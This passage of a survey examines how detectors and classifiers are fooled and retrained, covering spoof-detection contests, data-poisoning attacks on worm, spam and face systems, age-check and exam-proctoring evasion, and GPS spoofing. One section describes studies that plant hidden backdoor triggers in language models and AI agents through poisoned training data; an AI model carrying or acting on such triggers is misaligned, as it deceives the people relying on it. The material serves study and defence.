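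Only three detectors for ordinary scanners entered in 2025. The one with the best overall balance accepted 27.3 percent of fakes as living fingers and refused 1.3 percent of genuine ones. With the identity check included, 16.5 percent of fakes got through. Another detector accepted only 16.4 percent of fakes, but its complete system refused 99.7 percent of attempts by the real owners. The third reportedly accepted 96.2 percent of fakes in one challenge and had an overall accuracy of 84.9 percent in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same detector and recordings. ScreenSpoof fakes, which first appeared in the competition four years earlier, were generally harder to detect than the others.

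A separate challenge used photographs of fingers taken with phones. The only entry was at least 95 percent accurate on pictures from two iPhone models and a Samsung Galaxy, but only 56 percent accurate on pictures from a Huawei P20 Pro. Its training data included images from the iPhones and the Samsung but not from the Huawei. The unfamiliar camera is the most obvious explanation for the gap, though the fakes also differed somewhat between phones, which may have contributed. A developer who tested only on iPhones would not have discovered the problem.

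### Recordings from social media

The fakes in ASVspoof and LivDet come from specialists who follow a plan. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) instead collected fakes that people had posted online, and looked for genuine recordings of the same people to compare with them. Their dataset contains 28 hours of speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages, from seven platforms including YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. It is divided into 18,168 genuine and 6,361 fake segments.

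They tested 11 published detectors. The table shows the equal error rates of four of them on one laboratory dataset and two collections from the internet. ALLM4ADD is based on a large language model that accepts audio, and the two detectors above it in the table use speech models pretrained on large datasets.

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild (English) | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.9% | 52.1% | 41.9% |
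| XLSR+AASIST | 0.2% | 7.3% | 49.4% |
| ML_SSLFG | 0.5% | 5.1% | 40.5% |
| ALLM4ADD | 0.4% | 27.0% | 43.7% |

All 11 detectors had error rates between 40 and 50 percent on ML-ITW, which makes them nearly useless on it. XLSR+AASIST and ML_SSLFG had still done fairly well on the English recordings from the internet, so a detector that does well on one collection of internet recordings may fail on another.

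The training data made a considerable difference. Li, Xue and colleagues trained the same XLSR+AASIST design separately on eight datasets. On ML-ITW, the version trained on ASVspoof 5 had an error rate of 42.9 percent. The version trained on SpoofCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, had the lowest error rate of the eight, but this was still high at 27.7 percent.

The labels in ML-ITW are less certain than those in ASVspoof 5, where the organisers made the fakes themselves. The researchers accepted a recording as fake if it was described as fake in the video, or if its content clearly contradicted the speaker's known beliefs. They checked the contradictions against reliable sources and dropped doubtful cases, but some errors may remain. Still, a great many labels would have to be wrong to explain rates above 40 percent.

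Pooling many sources can also raise the error rate. AASIST's error rate averaged 35.2 percent when the researchers calculated it separately for each language, but was 41.9 percent for all recordings together. If a detector tends to give higher scores in one language than in another, no single threshold will suit both. Error rates also varied widely between languages. AASIST's was 4.7 percent in Hungarian and 53.9 percent in Ukrainian, while ML_SSLFG's was 1.4 percent in Hebrew and 80.4 percent in French. Some of these languages have few recordings, so the extreme figures may be partly due to chance.

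Users of ML-ITW should also watch for a new shortcut. About 92 percent of the segments from YouTube are genuine, while 86 percent of those from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, are fake. A detector trained on ML-ITW could therefore do quite well by recognising how each platform compresses sound. Collecting real-world data doesn't remove shortcuts, because the way people share fakes also creates patterns.

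A detector that works when a company installs it may become less accurate without any visible failure, because speech software and compression keep changing. The company can watch for a shift in the scores, which would mean that the incoming recordings have changed, but it can't tell from the scores alone whether the cause is a new kind of fake or a new phone. A fake that the detector confidently accepts gets the same kind of score as a genuine call. To measure the error rate, somebody has to keep collecting new recordings whose true labels are known, including fakes made with the latest software.

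### An attacker who returns after the update

A blind test can show how well a detector copes with fakes that its developers did not have. This is much more informative than its accuracy on familiar fakes, and the LivDet results show how much the two can differ. But the organisers choose the attacks before they receive the final detectors. In ASVspoof 5, contributors practised their attacks against stand-in detectors, and nobody practised against the winning entries afterwards.

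An adaptive attacker would start with the finished detector, pick the kind of fake it handles worst and try to improve that fake. The Malafide filter shows how much this might achieve, since it made a moderately successful fake indistinguishable from real speech to AASIST. The new detector's later success against both filters is encouraging, but those filters were fitted to older systems, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against a filter fitted to it.

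The competitions resemble a slow collect-and-retrain loop. Organisers introduce a new way of making fakes, developers study the results, and the next edition includes new detectors and new fakes. However, a round takes two years or more, the participants change, and the people who make the fakes don't have to beat the previous winner. Error rates could fall because detectors improved or because the fakes were easier to detect, and rise for the opposite reasons.

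Organisers could learn more by adding a second stage. Contributors would practise against the best entries, as they already do against the stand-ins, and new contributors would attack the retrained versions. The platform for uploading fakes and returning scores already exists, so the second stage would mainly need contributors' time and the work of retraining.

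## Experiments on contributors who corrupt the training data

People who supply deceptive examples also influence the next model. Developers who repeatedly collect such examples and retrain on them often pay strangers to supply them, and some systems learn directly from their opponents. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2019) lists data poisoning among the ways publishers and advertisers could attack ad-blockers that need regular retraining.

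Bad data can come from saboteurs, who want the next model to fail, perhaps only on inputs they plan to use later. It can also come from participants who fake the work for the money and don't care about the model. Honest participants can also make mistakes, such as standing up for half a minute during a trial labeled "sitting". They will usually correct a mistake once somebody points it out, whereas saboteurs and fakers who are blocked look for another way to submit bad data.

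### Correct labels don't stop a saboteur

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) showed in *Paragraph* that an attacker can do great damage even if every label is correct. They attacked Polygraph, which protects servers from worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer). Its simplest method collects samples of a worm, finds the byte sequences that occur in all of them, and blocks any traffic that contains all of those sequences. The attacker writes the worm, and therefore all of the malicious training data.

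In the most damaging attack, the worm starts with 400 sequences that it doesn't need:

1. Every early copy contains all 400, so they become part of the blocking rule.
2. The worm drops one of them. New copies no longer match the rule, and all of them get through.
3. A slower, more accurate detector catches a new copy, and retraining removes the missing sequence from the rule.
4. The worm drops another sequence, and the cycle repeats until none are left.

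Newsome and colleagues modeled an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, optimistically assuming that every update reached them instantly. An ordinary worm that varied its code infected 4,990 computers before Polygraph had the five samples it needed. With the 400 extra sequences, the worm infected 330,000. Polygraph kept all its old samples, so following the usual advice to retain earlier data did not protect it.

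This attack works because the rule requires every sequence to be present. Polygraph's other method adds up evidence from the sequences and resists the attack if its threshold is set well. But an attacker can defeat that method too, by adding sequences to the worm that occur together in a small share of legitimate traffic. Each copy of the worm contains only some of these sequences, so legitimate messages that contain all of them look more suspicious than the worm. The defender then has to block those messages or let the worm through, even with more samples.

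Someone paid to fake walking could try something similar by tapping the phone every ten seconds in each fake recording. The label would be correct, because the person is seated, but the classifier might learn to treat taps as the sign of a fake. The saboteur could later shake the phone without tapping to avoid detection. Redwood's text classifier may have learned a similar quirk by accident from its contractors' strange word choices.

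### One percent of the messages

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, gave the attacker a much smaller share of the data. Their target was SpamBayes, a filter that an organisation might retrain every week on the mail it receives. The attacker could only send messages that the organisation would correctly label as spam, but filled them with ordinary words. Before some adjustments, SpamBayes gives each word the score

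*s* / (*s* + *h*)

where *s* is the share of spam that contains the word and *h* is the share of legitimate mail that does. Suppose that "budget" appears in 5 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, which marks it as a legitimate word. If the attacker sends 101 messages that contain it, the score rises to 0.68.

The attack messages contained 90,000 common words from online discussion groups. When they made up 1 percent of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. However, when the attack mail made up 2 percent of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

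A more selective attacker might want to hide a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues added 100 attack messages to a training set of 5,000 and assumed the attacker could guess half the words in the target. The filter then misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

### Teaching a phone a new face

Some face recognition systems update the owner's stored template after enrolment to keep up with changes such as ageing. They use new images that match the template with high confidence. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) shows how an attacker can use these updates to replace the owner's face with their own. The attacker presents a series of printed faces, each a little closer to the attacker's own, and the updates gradually move the template towards the attacker's face.

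The number of fakes needed depends on how the system updates its template. Let *D* be the distance between the owner's template and the attacker's face, *d* the largest distance from the template at which the system will learn from an image, and *n* the number of images in the original template. If every new image has a weight of 1/*n*, each fake moves the template by at most *d*/*n*, so the attacker needs at least *nD*/*d* fakes. If the system instead averages all the images it has ever accepted, each new image has less weight than the one before, and the number rises to about *n*(e^(*D*/*d*) − 1). The table shows the results for *n* = 10.

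| Distance to the attacker's face | Fakes needed, fixed weight | Fakes needed, average of all images |
|---|---|---|
| *D* = *d* | 10 | 17 |
| *D* = 2*d* | 20 | 64 |
| *D* = 3*d* | 30 | 191 |

The slower method is safer, but it also adapts more slowly when the owner's face really changes.

Biggio and colleagues tested every pairing of attacker and victim among 40 people. With the fixed weight, the system at first accepted the attacker's real face about 1 percent of the time. This rose to between 10 and 20 percent after five fakes, and to nearly 50 percent for most victims after ten. The test conditions favored the attacker, who knew the system perfectly and supplied all the updates. The owner's own logins would probably have slowed the drift. But the update threshold was already so strict that most owners' genuine images never triggered an update, so tightening it further would have defeated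 the purpose of updating.

*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems with several templates per person and to attackers with less knowledge. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tried it on neural networks, with simulated attackers who wore glasses in a computed colour pattern. Each template began with ten genuine images, and the attacker could add up to ten more. The attack counted as a success if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's photographs without the glasses. It succeeded in over 70 percent of cases when the attacker knew the network, and in about 15 percent when the attacker had to prepare the attack on a different one. The system kept the owner's old images, so it still accepted the owner almost as often as before. The owner would therefore have had little reason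 to suspect anything.

### When the number of examples matters more than their share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a few saboteurs can corrupt a language model even when its training dataset is large. They planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour only when it appears in the input. In the main experiment, the trigger was a short phrase that made the model produce gibberish.

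The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

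Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether the triggers would survive the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean text weakened one of the triggers. Later work also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs with triggers meant to make an AI agent misuse its software tools. No trigger worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 percent of the data, and triggers commonly worked only from about 1,000. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports that when a trigger required ten separate strings to appear together, even 10,000 examples were usually too few.

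The figure of 250 may not apply to a classifier on a phone. The smallest model in the 2025 study had 600 million parameters, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so a small classifier might need more. A saboteur also can't repeat a movement exactly, as they could a written phrase. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested models that choose actions from images. A plain red patch worked well as a trigger, but a patch of random noise gave weaker and less reliable control when only 5 percent of the examples of one action contained it.

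On the other hand, sensor datasets are so small that a saboteur may not need to be efficient. Saeb and colleagues' 14 participants each produced ten minutes of honest data, or roughly 8,400 windows in total at one per second. A five-minute trial adds about 300 windows, so a single participant could supply more than 250 poisoned examples in one trial, equal to about 3 percent of the honest data. Because the windows overlap, they contain less information than 300 separate documents would. Researchers would have to measure how many poisoned windows it takes to plant a trigger in such a classifier.

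### Participants who fake the work

Fraud for money is probably more common than sabotage. *Detection and Remediation of Malicious Actors for Studies Involving Remote Data Collection* (Bracken, Wolcott and colleagues, 2022) describes a health study that paid people up to $90 to answer surveys for 12 weeks while an app recorded data from their phones' sensors. Staff never met the participants. The study began in March 2020 and had more than 3,000 participants by the end of April.

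That summer, daily registrations rose from around 50 to over 100, although the team was running no new advertisements. Android users began to outnumber iPhone users by two to one. Suspiciously many participants gave their city as Los Angeles or Brooklyn, and much of the automated traffic came from countries where the study had never advertised. The most useful clue was that the app's records listed up to three times as many devices as the database that stored the actual data, because the fakers had sent messages saying they had completed surveys but had not uploaded any.

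Bracken and colleagues don't say how many fakers there were. If all the surplus devices were fraudulent, up to two thirds of the registrations were fake at the worst point. The share of bad sensor data was much lower, since most fakers never uploaded any, and the team concluded that the large majority of the data was genuine. This is only partly reassuring for a collect-and-retrain loop, because these fakers skipped the sensor data only when they could get paid without it. A project that pays for recordings would give them a reason to fabricate some.

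The team stopped payments, paused recruitment for 45 days and wrote rules to exclude suspicious accounts, such as those that reused a device or had no stored first survey. It rejected other rules, including one against people who left after a few days, because honest participants also drop out. Within hours of a block on foreign internet addresses, the fakers were routing their traffic through US addresses. The team also began to pay monthly instead of weekly, partly so that fakers would have fewer chances to learn how they had been detected.

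The team withheld payment from some honest people because the app had failed to upload their sensor data. It identified many of them through messages and paid them later. The team had chosen to risk excluding honest people rather than paying fraudsters, since it could correct a missed payment but not recover money from a fraudster.

Honest mistakes are less dangerous than sabotage if they don't follow a pattern that someone can exploit. Their effect should also depend more on their share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of a language model's training text without trying to plant a trigger, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The decline was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that varied with model size and training time. More clean data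 should therefore help against scattered mistakes, even where it doesn't remove a trigger. But if many participants misunderstand the same instruction, the classifier may learn their misunderstanding.

### Defences and what they cost

An experimenter who watches the participants can confirm what they did, which catches most mistakes and makes faking pointless, as label checks do in text studies. But somebody has to be present or review video, which limits the number of participants and how long they can practise. Observation also can't stop attacks like those on Polygraph and SpamBayes, where all the labels were correct. Newsome and colleagues suggest examining which features an attack needs. In a phone study, an experimenter could ask the participant to repeat the fake without the taps and see whether it still works.

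A limit on each person's contribution reduces what one saboteur can do, provided it applies to the right unit. A limit of 1 percent of messages would not have protected SpamBayes, because the attack messages were so long. A percentage also becomes less strict as the dataset grows. One percent of 10,000 examples is 100, but 1 percent of a million is 10,000, far more than the number that planted a trigger in Souly and colleagues' models. Developers can't rely on adding clean data either, since *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that some triggers partly survived when the researchers doubled it. A fixed limit on the number of examples is safer, but one person can get around it by opening several accounts, as happened in the health study. When the data is deliberate deception, a limit also discards some work by the most talented imitators, who supply the most useful fakes.

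Developers can also test each contribution before they accept it. Nelson and colleagues trained small spam filters with and without a given message and compared their accuracy on 50 other messages. They repeated this five times per message and rejected any message that lowered accuracy too much. The test caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack on a single future message, because nothing in the test data resembled the target. A hidden trigger would escape for the same reason. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a defender with correct labels can reconstruct a trigger, but needs about as many examples as the attacker used.

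The test data must come from people the developers trust, and such data may not exist. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a phone has no separate set of verified images of its owner. In a collect-and-retrain loop, the test may also reject good examples. Dinan and colleagues' classifier raised more false alarms on ordinary comments after training on real attacks, so a strict test of accuracy on ordinary data might have rejected the messages that made it more robust.

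If bad data get through, developers can return to an earlier version. Lovisotto and colleagues designed a method that does this automatically for face templates. It calculates the cosine of the angle between two successive updates, which is close to 1 when both move the template in the same direction, as an attacker's fakes do. The method detected over 99 percent of attacks at the second fake and then removed the fakes from the template. But honest changes can also move the template in one direction. The equal error rate was between 5 and 8 percent for all honest changes together, and almost 15 percent for one network when people wore glasses or sunglasses. An attacker might also avoid detection by waiting for the owner to unlock the phone between fakes.

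Undoing an update to a shared classifier is harder, because the developers need to know which examples came from whom. This can conflict with privacy. In the health study, staff were not allowed to see participants' locations, though the locations might have exposed some of the fakers. Going back to an old model also leaves the system vulnerable again to every trick the newer one had learned to catch. Retraining without the suspect's examples avoids most of that loss, but attackers can keep exploiting the corrupted model until the new one is ready.

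## What has happened in deployed systems

Systems in daily use can reveal tricks that paid participants would never have tried. These systems face many more attackers than any experiment does, over years instead of a single session, and the attackers have motives other than a participant's fee. Attackers also teach each other. In BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 for the UK government, half of those who had got past an online age check said they had learned how from friends their own age.

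A successful deception usually looks like an honest input, so the company running the system may never learn of it. Companies also seldom publish how they retrain their systems or how often people fool them. When they do publish the share of attempts they block, the figure can be far too high. Suppose people try to fool a face check 1,000 times. The check rejects 600 attempts and accepts 400, and the company later discovers four of those 400 through complaints. It then knows of only 604 attempts, so it can honestly report that it blocked 99.3 percent of them, although it blocked only 60 percent of all attempts.

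### Face ID and the Vietnamese mask

In September 2017, Apple announced Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face. NPR reported that Phil Schiller, a marketing executive, said at the launch that Apple had worked with professional mask makers and Hollywood makeup artists to protect against fakes. He showed lifelike faces and called them "actual masks used by the engineering team to train the neural network", according to a transcript by Bkav (2017), a Vietnamese security company. Few large companies have said publicly that they trained a recognition system on deliberate fakes.

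According to Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), the phone projects more than 30,000 infrared dots onto the face to measure its shape, and also takes a flat infrared picture. Neural networks compare the result with the owner's stored template, and Apple trained another network to detect photos and masks. The chance that a random person could unlock the phone with their own face was about one in a million, and the phone asked for a passcode after five failed matches. Apple gave no error rate for masks, and did not say how many it had used or whether the mask makers got another try after the network had been trained on their masks.

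Face ID was hard to fool. For WIRED's *We Tried Really Hard To Beat Face ID—and Failed (So Far)* (2017), a makeup artist copied a staff writer's face in silicone, gelatin, vinyl, plaster and plastic. The project cost thousands of dollars, and none of the masks worked. The phone accepted or refused each mask without giving a score, so the team could not tell whether any had come close. WIRED also noted that Schiller had never said that all of Apple's own masks had failed.

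On 10 November 2017, a week after the iPhone X went on sale, Bkav released a video of a mask unlocking one. The mask cost about $150 and had a 3D-printed frame, a silicone nose and flat printed images for the eyes. Bkav's vice president, Ngo Tuan Anh, repeated the demonstration several times for Reuters, and it appeared to work each time (*A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple’s iPhone X*, 2017). He declined to enroll a face again and then try the mask, saying that adjusting the mask could take up to nine hours.

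Face ID keeps updating its template of the user's face after enrolment. If the phone narrowly fails to recognise a face and the user immediately enters the passcode, it takes another picture and adds the measurements to the template. Someone could use this to train the phone to accept a mask, much as the simulated attackers in the template-poisoning studies trained a system to accept a new face. Bkav said it never entered the passcode while making the mask.

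That rules out one way the phone could have learned the mask, but Apple wrote that after a successful unlock, the phone may also keep the new measurements for a limited number of further unlocks. Later demonstrations may therefore have been easier once the mask had worked for the first time. Bkav replied that its phone still rejected the mask from other angles, and that a phone that had learned the mask would have accepted it. This is fairly weak evidence, since a phone that had learned the mask from one angle might still reject it from another.

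Bkav also didn't explain how it got past the limit of five failed attempts during hours of adjustment without using the passcode. Presumably the owner's face unlocked the phone between attempts, which a thief could not arrange. The company called its work a proof of concept and said the limit would matter only in a real attack.

On 27 November, Bkav announced a second mask, made of stone powder with infrared images of the eyes, that cost about $200. MacRumors' *iPhone X Face ID Again Unlocked With Mask* (2017) reported Bkav's claim that the mask had unlocked a phone immediately after the owner enrolled, with the strictest security settings switched on. If true, this would answer the objection about learning, but the evidence was Bkav's own video of the mask opening a phone that the company had set up. NPR could not verify the company's claims, and Apple declined to comment to NPR or Reuters.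 Bkav also made smartphones, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

Ngo argued that the mask worked because Apple had taught its network to distinguish completely real faces from completely fake ones, so a "half-real half-fake" face could get through. This resembles Tramèr and Boneh's finding that a network trained on two attacks separately can be weak against a blend of them. But Bkav never made clear in what sense a mask with printed eyes is half real. It also published no comparison with masks that differed only in this respect, so the mask may just have been a better copy than the others.

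Apple also had little chance to learn from attacks on customers' phones. Face data stays on the device unless the owner asks for technical support, agrees to a week of recording and approves the pictures before sending them, which a thief with a good mask will not do. This design protects customers' privacy and makes it hard for strangers to poison the shared model, but Apple has to find or make most of its fakes itself.

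### Facial age checks in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the UK began requiring online services to use effective age checks to keep children away from the most harmful content. Australia followed on 10 December with a minimum age of 16 for social media. One common method is facial age estimation, in which a program estimates a user's age from a video selfie. Providers usually combine it with a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.

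Users beat some of these checks within days. *Reddit and Discord’s UK age verification can be defeated* describes how Tom Warren of The Verge pointed his phone at a monitor showing the main character of the video game *Death Stranding* in July 2025. Discord's check, run by k-ID, required him to open and close his mouth, so he used the game's facial expressions. Reddit's check, run by Persona, required head movements, so he moved the game's camera. Both checks accepted the character within seconds, but a third, which Yoti ran for Bluesky, did not.

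Persona's head of fraud told The Verge that the company had blocked "well over 99%" of these attempts. He did not say how Persona had counted successful attempts, and the figure could be far too high if the company missed most of them. He also said Persona was continually strengthening its systems, but gave no details.

In 2026 a developer released a free web page designed to bypass Discord's age check, using a 3D character whose head and jaw users could move with a keyboard or game controller. 404 Media's *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* reported the developer's claim that the tool worked. According to TechSpot, k-ID said it was monitoring attempts to get around its checks. Discord reportedly added a blink test, and the developer was reportedly considering an update to make the character blink. If those reports are right, the attack and response resembled those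 in the experiments, except that Discord added a test and may not have retrained anything.

A privacy rule would make it difficult to retrain on these attacks. Discord says in its *Age Assurance Update FAQ* that it will work only with providers whose facial age estimation runs entirely on the user's device. If the video never leaves the device, the provider can't add it to a training set. Because the attack tool is public, the provider can still use it to produce as many fakes as it likes.

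A simpler trick, drawing on a moustache, got much more publicity. Euronews (2026) reported on research by the online-safety organisation Internet Matters, which surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. One mother said she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing on a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and the check had then put his age at 15. Euronews wrote that a third of children had got past a check in the previous two months, some with drawn moustaches. But AVPA, the age-check providers' trade association, says in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the moustache stories came only from focus groups, which Internet Matters confirmed. The stories therefore don't show how common the trick is or how often it fails.

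The association has an interest in playing down the problem, but its criticism of the numbers is fair. The three most common methods in the survey, none of which deceives a face classifier, were giving a false date of birth (13 percent of children), using somebody else's login (9 percent) and using somebody else's device (8 percent).

AVPA's claim that credible liveness detection should stop a drawn moustache is less convincing, because a boy with a drawn moustache is still a living person in front of the camera and can blink and turn his head on request. The mistake is in the age estimate, so collecting deceptive examples should help. Developers could ask children of known ages to make themselves look older and add the pictures that fool the system to the training data.

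The BMG survey, from May 2026, gives a better idea of how common disguises are. Of all the children, 39 percent said they had got past some kind of age check, and 24 percent had done so by pretending to be someone old enough. Among the latter, 45 percent mentioned a false date of birth, while only 6 percent mentioned disguises or altered images. That is about

0.24 × 0.06 ≈ 1.4 percent

of all children. Only 26 percent had ever met a facial age check, so disguises may have been used by about one in 18 of those who had a reason to try one. These are rough figures, because children may not want to admit what they did, or may exaggerate it.

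Official tests were more favourable to the technology. The Australian Government said that its trial had assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, and that tools existed to counter AI-generated fakes, forged documents and attempts to hide a user's location. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*, on age estimation, reports that most systems had defences against presentation attacks, but that wrong refusals and misclassifications were more common when faces were partly covered, the light was bad or the camera was poor. Attackers can create all of these conditions on purpose. The trial also relied partly on the vendors' own accounts. The disclaimer in the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) on Yoti lists self-declared information and interviews alongside test results.

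After the Australian law took effect, the regulator found problems with how platforms used age checks. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same check until the result was 16 or over. Some also encouraged users who had already said they were under 16 to take a check. Clayton Utz's *Social media minimum age restrictions* explains that these checks sometimes used facial age estimation on people close to the age limit, for whom errors are more common.

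Many new users did not have to fool a classifier because they never encountered one, so a better classifier would make no difference to them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* that testers who had helped to design the country's age-check regime opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof.

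An eSafety spokesperson told Biometric Update that age-estimation tools need consistent training and retraining. The providers' public statements mention monitoring, strengthening and new liveness tests but give no error rates from before and after a change, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether retraining on real attacks has made these checks harder to fool.

### Students paid to cheat in an exam

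Universities that use exam-monitoring software also don't know about the cheating it misses. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands avoided this problem by choosing the cheaters in advance. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes their mock exam, which 30 computer science students took. The researchers asked six students to cheat in any way they could devise, preferably with technical methods, and five others to act nervously without cheating. The remaining 19 behaved normally.

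The program, Proctorio, recorded sound, video and computer use. It gave each student a suspicion score from 0 to 100, based on measures such as head movement, noise, and copying and pasting. It also counted ways a student differed from the rest of the group. Staff who did not know the students' roles then reviewed the recordings.

| | Cheating students (6) | Honest students (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Proctorio | 0 | 0 |
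| Suspected by human reviewers | 1 | 1 |

Several cheaters ran the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that left their real one free for other programs. Proctorio detected the unusual screen sizes this produced, but many honest students had them too. Other cheaters got help through audio calls or WhatsApp.

Bergmans and colleagues conclude that the program's ability to detect cheating is very close to zero, but six cheats are too few to establish this. A program that caught 39 percent of cheats would still miss all six about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The cheats were also more skilled than most students, knew one another and could share ideas. But their results did not count, so they had less reason to prepare than someone who might fail a degree.

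The human reviewers relied partly on the software to decide what to watch. They watched a whole recording only if its suspicion score was above 30, and only spot-checked it if the score was 20 or lower. They found the videos so boring that they ended up clicking through the moments the software had highlighted. A cheat who fooled the software was therefore likely to get past the reviewers too.

Afterwards, the researchers, who knew which students had cheated, looked for Proctorio settings that would expose each one by changing how much weight it gave to each measure. This is similar to retraining on deceptive examples, but more likely to succeed because they could tailor the settings to one person. Three of the six could not be exposed under any settings. The measures that Proctorio calculated evidently didn't separate these three from honest students, so collecting more examples of the same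 kind of cheating would not have helped.

A model trained on the raw recordings might have found signs that the program's measures left out. But the reviewers pointed out that a laptop camera doesn't show what a student is doing below the chest, so notes or a phone can stay hidden. A second camera could show them, but students would have less privacy.

### Rewards for movement, and a second sensor

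People also cheat systems that pay for movement. The phone-rocking machines described in *Real Steps or Not* show that there is a market for fake walking, but not how many people use them or how much those people earn. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on false satellite positioning, says that ride-hailing drivers could make their phones register a longer trip than they drove, and so charge the passenger more.

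A phone works out its position from the timing of satellite signals. These are very weak, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out with forged ones and make the phone calculate a false position. This is called spoofing. Forged signals don't affect the phone's motion sensors, so the phone can compare the two:

gap = position according to the satellites − position predicted from the motion sensors

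Suppose a phone is lying on a table while forged signals make it appear to speed up steadily from rest to 10 metres per second in five seconds, covering 25 metres. Real movement like this would produce an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, but the motion sensors register almost none, so the position calculated from their readings stays the same. The two positions therefore differ by about 25 metres, which should be enough to raise an alarm.

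The comparison works only over short periods, because small sensor errors add up. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared shifts the predicted position by ½ × 0.05 × 5² ≈ 0.6 metres after five seconds, but by 90 metres after a minute. The phone therefore has to keep correcting its prediction with satellite data. An attacker who moves the false position slowly enough could probably hide within the normal error.

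In the most thorough study that Argo and colleagues describe, researchers combined the two kinds of data with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next measurement and weighs it against the actual one. They set an alarm threshold from the gaps between predicted and actual measurements, with and without spoofing. Strong forged signals reliably pushed the gaps past this threshold on all three phones they tested. However, the gaps also grew without an attack when the satellite signals were weak or bounced off obstacles, which made it hard to keep false alarms rare. The typical gap differed somewhat between phones.

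The evidence comes from field tests because, according to Argo and colleagues, current Android phones have no built-in defence against spoofing. The principle is still attractive because the defender doesn't need a collection of previous attacks. The threshold depends mainly on how well the two sensors agree in honest use, so the method can catch new kinds of forgery as long as they affect only one sensor.

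An exercise app could check whether the phone has travelled as far as its step count implies. At 0.7 metres per step, 6,000 steps should cover about 4.2 kilometres, while a phone in a machine that rocks it to fake steps stays in place. But someone on a treadmill also stays in place, so the app would have to reject some honest exercise or accept other evidence for it. Someone could also run the machine on a bus, or use software to forge both readings. A second sensor makes cheating harder mainly when the attacker has to deceive both sensors at once and keep their readings consistent.

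### Challenges, limits on attempts and smaller rewards

Asking a person to respond to a challenge also makes a fake harder to produce. If a face check chooses three movements at random from a list of eight, there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, so a video recorded in advance will rarely contain the right one. Challenges offer much less protection against a computer-generated character that someone controls live, because it can perform any of the sequences on request. Adding a blink test helps only until the character is updated to blink. Retraining has a similar weakness, but a new challenge may be quicker to introduce because nobody has to collect examples first.

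Limiting attempts addresses a different weakness, which is that attackers can otherwise keep trying. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, a presentation by Australia's Department of Home Affairs, Prince reports that people pointed a phone at a still picture on a monitor and adjusted the camera angle to get past the liveness and image quality checks. They used the system's responses as feedback, like the participants who listened for a beep while shaking their phones.

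The limit also affects honest users. Suppose an age check wrongly accepts a 15-year-old on 10 percent of attempts and wrongly refuses a 16-year-old on 20 percent, with each attempt independent.

| Attempts allowed | 15-year-olds who get in | 16-year-olds kept out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 65% | almost none |

Attempts by the same person are not independent, and a 15-year-old who changes the lighting or draws on a moustache may pass more often than these figures suggest. A strict limit on attempts is easiest to accept when honest users have another way to get access. Face ID could stop after five failures because the owner knew the passcode. An age check can fall back on an identity document, though some 16-year-olds don't have one and many users would rather not upload it.

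Smaller rewards can also make up for a mediocre classifier. Cheating is worth the money only if the chance of success times the reward is greater than the cost. If a year's insurance discount is worth $100 and a rocking machine costs $5, the insurer has to keep the machine's success rate below 5 percent to make it a bad buy. If the discount is worth $20, any rate below 25 percent is enough. But a smaller discount also gives honest customers less reason to exercise.

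Penalties also affect whether people try to cheat. In the BMG survey, children who had got past age checks were asked what would stop them. The most common answer, at 44 percent, was a check that was harder to beat, while 40 percent chose a permanent ban and 39 percent a message to their parents. The children were predicting their own behaviour, so the order of the answers is more informative than the exact percentages. A permanent ban is a harsh response to a classifier's mistake, so a system that imposes one would need a much lower rate of false accusations than one that asks the user to try again.

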